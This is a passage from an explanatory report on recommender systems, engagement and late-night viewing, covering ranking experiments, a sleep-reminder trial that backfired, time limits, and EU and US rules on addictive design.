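Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform's best strategy is "locally greedy", meaning that in each round it recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment, without planning further ahead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user currently has. It also assumes that the value of each option is fixed. But each episode shortens the bedtime viewer's night, and losing a third hour of sleep is probably worse for her than losing the first, so a platform that plans only one round at a time could underestimate the harm.

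Real platforms know much less. Anwar and colleagues propose estimating enrichment and temptation from a combination of ratings and choices, on the assumption that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. They suggest brief surveys to find out how valuable people's other activities are on average. The platform can then use this formula:

Expected enrichment = (chance she accepts × enrichment of the item) + (chance she declines × average enrichment of her alternatives)

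The formula assumes that how tempting an alternative is is unrelated to how enriching it is, which is false for the viewer. Suppose the service considers a clip show with an enrichment of 3 and a score of 4.2. She would choose it over sleep but not over her phone. If s is 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2.4, or about 2.5, slightly better than the 2.4 she gets with no offer. But whenever she declines the clip show, she is on her phone, which is worth 1 rather than the 2.4 used in the formula. Her true average with the offer is 1.4, so it makes her worse off.

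### The simulation and MovieLens results

To test the recommender, Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside activities. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm recommended 15 items a round for 50 rounds. The researchers repeated this five times and added up the enrichment users got on and off the platform. They compared their method with four others, which ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or predicted clicks.

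Their method gave users the most enrichment in every scenario they report, even when it had to estimate users' tastes and alternatives from past data. The paper shows the size of the advantage only in charts, without giving numbers.

Among the other methods, ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment when the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives. In the researchers' example, a user might otherwise gamble online. An informational video about language models won't hold his attention, but cat videos might, and so might *MythBusters*, which is also educational. When the platform's items were more tempting and less enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks drew people away from better activities. A student who should be preparing for an exam is better off being shown the informational video, since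 he will probably stop watching and go back to his books.

For a more realistic test, they used MovieLens data containing 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. Their method again did best, ahead of ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks. But the data do not record what the site recommended or which recommendations people declined, so the researchers simulated both. They also assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, and counted films outside their sample as the outside activities, so the test did not include alternatives to watching films, such as sleep.

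More importantly, the researchers fitted their own model to the ratings and then treated its estimates as the truth about the simulated users. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. Checking whether they do would require a test on real viewers.

### What happens when people get what they say they want

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted to see. Over two weeks in February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm selected for each of 806 users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

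Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So the algorithm held people's attention longer but only very slightly improved how much they valued what they saw.

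The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated best out of the roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed. The drop in hostility came mostly from showing fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so what people want on reflection can still be partisan. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

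This third feed was a hypothetical re-ranking that nobody used. Participants did receive recommendations in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). First, 898 participants rated news articles by how much they "actually" wanted to read them and how much they would "ideally" want to. Models trained on these ratings could then predict both preferences for new people. In the main experiment, 6,488 participants reacted to 42 posts and then each received one recommended article, chosen by their predicted actual preference, their predicted ideal preference or at random.

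The table covers the 2,504 participants whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
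| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service. The algorithm for ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one for actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

People may have answered in ways that made them look good, since someone who has just read about personal finance has a reason to say the time was well spent. But they admitted to enjoying it less, so they weren't simply praising whatever sounded respectable. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants found the feeds they arranged for an imaginary person more satisfying than one built for engagement, though they were judging their own work.

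The first row supports another objection, that people ignore worthy recommendations. Participants had to read something, and their only alternative to the recommended article was a random one from a set of ten. Even so, 60% of those with an ideal recommendation chose the random article. Khambatta and colleagues then had everybody read the recommended one, so the later rows include many people who would normally have skipped it. On a real service, only people who accepted the recommendation would benefit, and the others might look for the story about the paternity scandal instead.

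For the bedtime viewer, the most relevant comparison is missing, because participants could not choose to stop reading and go to sleep.

### Whether a company would gain by it

Meta's surveys improved both satisfaction and engagement, so a company has good reason to use them. But sending a viewer to bed reduces viewing that night. Khambatta and colleagues expect companies that profit from engagement to resist even a loss of clicks as modest as the one in their experiment.

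A company might accept the loss if the user stayed a customer for longer. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why she might. In its model, good recommendations make people use a service more often, but extended use reduces their interest, so a system that never suggests breaks can exhaust it. This gives a company a reason to suggest breaks, but only if they lead to more viewing later.

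There is little evidence yet on whether it does. Meta says its interest survey improved retention, without saying by how much or for how long. Bakhshi and colleagues measured returns over 14 days and say that their results do not establish longer-run value to users. Participants in the news experiment said they were slightly more likely to use the service again, but the researchers did not check whether people would come back.

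Short experiments are also biased against the earlier bedtime. Suppose a viewer who stays up late watches 60 hours a month and cancels after a year, a total of 720 hours. If the service let her stop at 10:30, she might watch 40 hours a month, and the service would need to keep her for 18 months to reach the same total. A two-week test would record a one-third drop in her viewing but end long before the extra six months began.

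## Reminders, time limits and legal rules on design

A video service can remind people to go to sleep instead of changing how it ranks videos. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried this in spring 2022, but the reminders raised use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026).

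### The sleep-reminder experiment

The platform has more than 400 million daily users, who typically spend about 1.8 hours a day swiping through full-screen videos. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short clips in which they told viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform gave these clips extra points in its ranking for a random 10% of its registered users. The extra points applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until one clip appeared in a user's feed. Everyone else kept the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from each group.

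The extra points made a reminder clip more likely to appear, but only about 18.5% of the treatment group received one, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The averages therefore include many people who never got a reminder. If the whole difference in use came from people who got a clip because of the extra points, the reminder raised their late-night use by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%. Across the whole group, the 2.18% rise in total use is a little over two minutes a day for someone who uses the app for 1.8 hours.

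The campaign lasted about a week, but total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, the last week the researchers measured.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender system. On their account, the system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because these people rarely saw such videos, the system had little data from them to correct the mistake. The campaign showed them a celebrity, they responded, and the system learned to show them more celebrity videos and related material. The researchers call this "forced exploration".

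Several results fit this explanation. People did not watch more of the app's live broadcasts, which its video ranking does not select. During the campaign, games' share of recommendations rose by 3.9% and books' share fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most, and the pattern continued for the following eight weeks.

Other results are less convincing. The share of celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to 2.06% of recommendations, although this average again includes many people who never got a reminder. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

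The feed may also have changed because the ranking takes account of the time of day, so people who stay up later see more of whatever the system shows at 3 a.m. If that includes more games and fewer books, the mix would change even if the system had learned nothing new about anyone's tastes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a different possibility, that the clips made people like the app more in general. They consider this unlikely because live viewing did not rise, but they cannot fully rule it out. The platform could test whether retraining caused the change by leaving responses to the reminders out of the training data for a random half of recipients.

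Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and videos. But they measured only use, not sleep or satisfaction, and leave open whether users were better off. Someone who watched longer at 3 a.m. may have found better videos or may just have found it harder to stop.

Other kinds of reminder might not backfire. This one was a video with a famous person in it, and the next video was one swipe away. A plain message that covers the screen would give the viewer less to enjoy and the recommender less to learn from. Still, the result shows why a company should test its reminders against a control group and keep measuring after the campaign ends. The platform could have judged this campaign a success if it had counted only how many people watched the clips.

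### Break prompts and commitment devices

A break prompt interrupts a person and suggests that she stop, while a commitment device, such as a time limit, is a restriction set in advance. The two suit different problems, as the earlier example of present bias shows.

In that example, the viewer valued an episode at 4 and the next day's tiredness at −6, but at 10:30 she counted only 60% of the tiredness, so watching beat going to bed by 0.4. If she already knows the time, a prompt showing it changes none of these numbers, and she will probably dismiss it. Suppose instead that at 8 pm she set a lock on the television, and that getting round it takes enough effort to lower the value of watching by 1. Going to bed now beats watching by 0.6, so she goes to bed.

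A more gripping episode needs a stronger lock. At 8 pm she plans to skip any episode worth less than 6. But at 10:30 an episode worth just under 6 is worth almost 2.4 more to her than bed, so getting past the lock has to take 2.4 in effort to stop her from watching any episode she planned to skip.

A lock that strong causes trouble on the night of a finale worth 7. At 8 pm she wants to watch it, because the pleasure outweighs the tiredness by 1. If she forgets to change the lock, she will force her way past it at 10:30, since 7 − 3.6 = 3.4 is more than 2.4. But the effort outweighs the 1 she gains, so she would have been better off in bed. A good lock should therefore let her make an exception at 8 pm but not at 10:30. The phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested had a similar rule, with changes taking effect the next day.

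The table applies the same reasoning to other explanations for late viewing.

| Why she keeps watching | Break prompt | Limit she set earlier |
|---|---|---|
| She has lost track of time | Should help, because she can now decide | Should help, though a prompt would be enough |
| She changes her mind when the moment comes | Little help | Should help if it is hard to undo |
| She watches out of habit | May help until dismissing it becomes a habit too | Should help, and may weaken the habit |
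| She wants an hour to herself | Little help | May take away time she values |

A naive viewer, who is sure she will stop after one episode, will not set a lock, even though she may need it most. A company can show prompts to everyone, including people who have never thought about their viewing habits. But it has less reason to make those prompts hard to ignore than a viewer has to set herself a strict limit.

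### What platforms offer at night

Many night-time tools on large platforms are prompts or quiet hours. YouTube's bedtime reminder appears at a time the user chooses. In September 2024, Instagram announced accounts for teenagers that mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In March 2025, TikTok announced that it would interrupt users under 16 after 10 p.m. with a full-screen message and calming music, followed by a second message that is harder to dismiss.

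Quiet hours should help a teenager who has put his phone down, but not one who is already scrolling.

There is little public evidence about how well these tools work. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could continue by entering a passcode. According to internal company documents that NPR reported on in 2024, the limit reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The average was still far above the limit, so many teenagers must have entered the passcode or turned the limit off.

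The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also found TikTok's tools inadequate. According to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission finds TikTok contravened Digital Services Act*, the Commission said that users could simply dismiss the time manager and that parental controls did too little because parents did not step in.

*Addictive online design* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, reviews what researchers know about policy measures, the gaps in the evidence and the points of debate. The experiments described so far suggest that a measure works better if it still applies when the user does nothing and if she cannot easily undo it at the time. Turning off autoplay on Netflix and setting limits on phone apps each reduced use by a little over 20 minutes a day. TikTok's passcode limit reduced it by less than two minutes, and the celebrity reminders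 increased it. This comparison is rough because the studies covered different services and people.

### Binding rules, preliminary findings and proposals

As of early December 2026, the EU had neither declared infinite scroll illegal nor banned addictive design, though news reports often say otherwise. The table shows the status of the main laws and cases.

| Law or case | Status | What it concerns |
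|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Binding EU law | Duties of online platforms, including managing risks to users |
| TikTok, February 2026 | Preliminary findings under that act | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, personalised recommendations |
| Meta, July 2026 | Preliminary findings under that act | The design of Facebook and Instagram |
| Digital Fairness Act, November 2026 | Proposal | Unfair commercial practices, including addictive features |
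| KIDS Act, 2026 | Proposal | Children's safety online |
| Los Angeles verdict, March 2026 | Jury verdict in one case | Negligent design by Meta and YouTube |
| New York and California laws, 2024 | Enacted state laws | Personalised feeds and night-time notifications for minors |

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission began investigating TikTok under the act on 19 February 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and published preliminary findings two years later. Such findings set out the Commission's case against a company, which can reply before any final decision.

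The Commission argues that TikTok constantly rewards users with new content, which can put them into "autopilot mode". According to EUbusiness, the Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night. The changes it suggested include disabling infinite scroll and adding screen-time breaks, which would affect the interface, and altering the recommender system, which would affect the ranking.

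TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Chris Stokel-Walker, a technology journalist. If the company loses, it could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker's article, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), also quotes the researcher Cecilia Isola, who expects the process to be slow because earlier cases took a year or more.

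On 10 July 2026 the Commission published similar findings on Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission said Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, though users could turn them back on. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the largest possible fine at about $12 billion. Meta has the right to reply before the Commission decides.

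Neither case would directly help the bedtime viewer. The rules behind them apply to online platforms, where users share content with the public, but her streaming service offers a catalogue it has licensed or produced itself.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would reach further because it would cover commercial practices towards consumers in general. The Commission announced the proposal on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on it. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

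Consumer law mostly protects people when they buy something, but the viewer buys nothing at 10:30. The proposal therefore counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of how existing law has developed. Regulators could then treat a design that misleads someone into staying much like one that misleads her into paying.

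Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using a service many days in a row, and certain interactions with AI. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wants stricter rules.

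An autoplay switch would give the bedtime viewer nothing new, because Netflix already has one. Many people who dislike autoplay leave it on anyway. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it was concerned about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

Domínguez de Olazábal objects that a switch leaves the work to users. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people began to blame the privacy rules. She also notes that, among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred features that stay off until the user turns them on. According to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*, 70% of respondents wanted binding rules. But people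 who answer such a consultation probably care about addictive design more than most, so neither figure is a good estimate of what Europeans in general want.

An off switch is easier to define for autoplay than for a chatbot. *Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje. Skończy się bezmyślne przewijanie* (Spider's Web, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that European regulators are also looking at how AI services keep users engaged. If a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, answers "good night" with a question about the user's day, it removes a stopping point, much as autoplay does. But users also come for friendly questions, and a switch that removed them all might leave a companion nobody wanted to talk to. A narrower rule could require the chatbot to let the conversation end once the user says good night.

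Under the proposal, a person's circumstances can also make her vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal lists exhaustion among the conditions that can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. But the draft refers to a "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Ordinary tiredness on a weeknight would probably not qualify, even though it may be one reason the viewer keeps watching.

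### The dispute over "addictive design"

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties. Critics of using the term in law include ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, which calls it a "made-up category". ITIF argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the features it covers cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also raise the question of whether books and television are addictive.

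The objection to the word "addictive" is reasonable, but a feature can keep people watching for longer than they want without causing a disorder. The objection to "excessive" is harder to answer, because unless the law sets a standard for excessive use, regulators will have to decide for themselves how much is too much. The user's own plan would be a better standard, since whether two hours of television is excessive depends on how long the person meant to watch.

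The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) agrees that "addictive design" lacks a precise definition, but proposes a broader one, in which design features, user data and algorithms work together to keep people on a service. If so, a separate switch for each feature would miss part of the problem. A viewer who turned off autoplay would still see a home screen full of titles that the system predicts she will find hard to resist.

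The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with the harms the new act is meant to address. The Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms, and it exempts practices that older consumer law already covers. The companies' argument is therefore stronger for a platform like TikTok than for a streaming service.

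### Courts and state laws in the United States

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms. TikTok had settled before the trial. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, this was the first time a US jury had held major social media companies liable for addictive design. The damages were $6 million, about what Meta took in every 16 minutes in 2025. The verdict decides one case and does not require either company to change its design. Its main effect may come from the threat of further lawsuits, which could make companies more careful even without orders from a regulator.

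In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform can give anyone under 18 a feed that selects posts using data about the user. Both laws also restrict notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. NetChoice, a trade association that represents large technology companies, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it.

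These laws regulate the ranking itself, which an autoplay switch doesn't change. They might do little for a teenager who wants to watch one particular series, because he doesn't need a personalised feed to find the next episode. A rule on notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. also starts too late for someone who should be asleep by ten.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good and without her agreement. Critics of the measures described above often object that they are paternalistic, but this objection is much stronger against some of the measures than others.

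Giving viewers information interferes least with their choices, because a viewer who is reminded that it is 10:30 still has every option she had before. A reminder can annoy people it was not meant for, such as a nurse just home from a late shift, and the Chinese experiment is a reason not to assume that reminders are harmless. But if a reminder backfires, its designers have misjudged its effects, which is a different objection from paternalism.

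An off switch gives the viewer another option, so it is hard to call paternalistic. A limit she sets for herself is a less obvious case, because the lock stops her at 10:30 even if she wants to keep watching, though on her own instructions. Someone could still object that her decision at 8 pm should have no special authority over what she wants at 10:30. However, the law would only require the service to offer the lock, and a viewer who prefers to decide at 10:30 need not set one.

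Changing a default steers people. If autoplay is off by default, many viewers will never open the settings to turn it on, including some who would have liked it. The usual defence is that the company already steers those viewers by leaving autoplay on. This is a good reply to the claim that the present setting is neutral, but it does not prove that the opposite setting is better. The participants in the Netflix experiment were divided about keeping autoplay off, so their answers do not settle which setting is better either. The service could avoid choosing for people by asking each viewer once which she prefers, ideally early in the evening, before she is tired or halfway through a series.

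If the service has to choose a default, the harm from a wrong choice also matters. A viewer who wants autoplay but finds it off will notice at the end of the first episode and can turn it on in a minute. A viewer who would be better off without autoplay may lose sleep for months before she connects her tiredness with the setting. This is a reason to start with autoplay off, provided turning it on is easy and the service does not keep prompting viewers to do so.

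A ban removes the option for everyone, including people who don't have the problem it is meant to solve. Without autoplay, a fan who has set aside a Saturday for a whole series has to reach for the remote every hour, and so does a father holding a sleeping baby. The inconvenience is small. Still, a ban is easier to justify if hardly anyone would want the practice when asked in advance. The Digital Fairness Act's list of banned practices includes fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing an offer, which few people would choose. Many people like autoplay, however, and can say why.

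Some supporters of strict rules reject the charge of paternalism. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design can systematically undermine people's autonomy. On this view, a rule against such design protects people's ability to run their own lives. This is a good answer for a viewer who keeps setting a bedtime and missing it, because the rule helps her do what she had already decided. It does not work for someone who watches until one in the morning, knows he is losing sleep and is content. A law that stopped him for the sake of his sleep would be paternalistic, and its supporters would have to justify that paternalism.

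### Why children get different rules

Most of these arguments depend on an adult's own judgement, either her plan at 8 pm or her answer when asked in advance. The teenager who sleeps five hours and regrets nothing has no such plan, so the defence of a limit on him has to be openly paternalistic. Parents already decide many things for their children, who are still learning to judge long-term consequences, and a year of dozing through lessons can have lasting effects. It would be insulting for a government to apply the same reasoning to a woman of forty.

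The law also treats children differently because their parents, the usual safeguard, often can't see what they are watching, for example late at night. The Commission criticised TikTok partly because its parental controls depended on parents who did not use them. Strict defaults protect minors even when their parents are too busy to set controls. If parents can change the defaults, families can still make exceptions for a holiday or a finale.

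A complete ban needs a stronger justification than rules on design. AFP reported in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) that the Commission presented plans in autumn 2026 to keep children under 13 off social media. Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International, quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, says that governments also have a duty to protect children's right to take part in the digital world, and should concentrate on fixing the design of the platforms. For example, a twelve-year-old might use a social network to talk to a cousin abroad in the afternoon. A ban on under-13s would end those conversations, but a rule that turned off autoplay and night-time notifications would not affect them.

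Rules for minors also affect adults, because a service has to know which users are minors before it can apply the rules. If it relies on the age that users type in, a twelve-year-old can claim to be twenty. If it checks more thoroughly, adults may have to prove their age to use features that the law denies to children.
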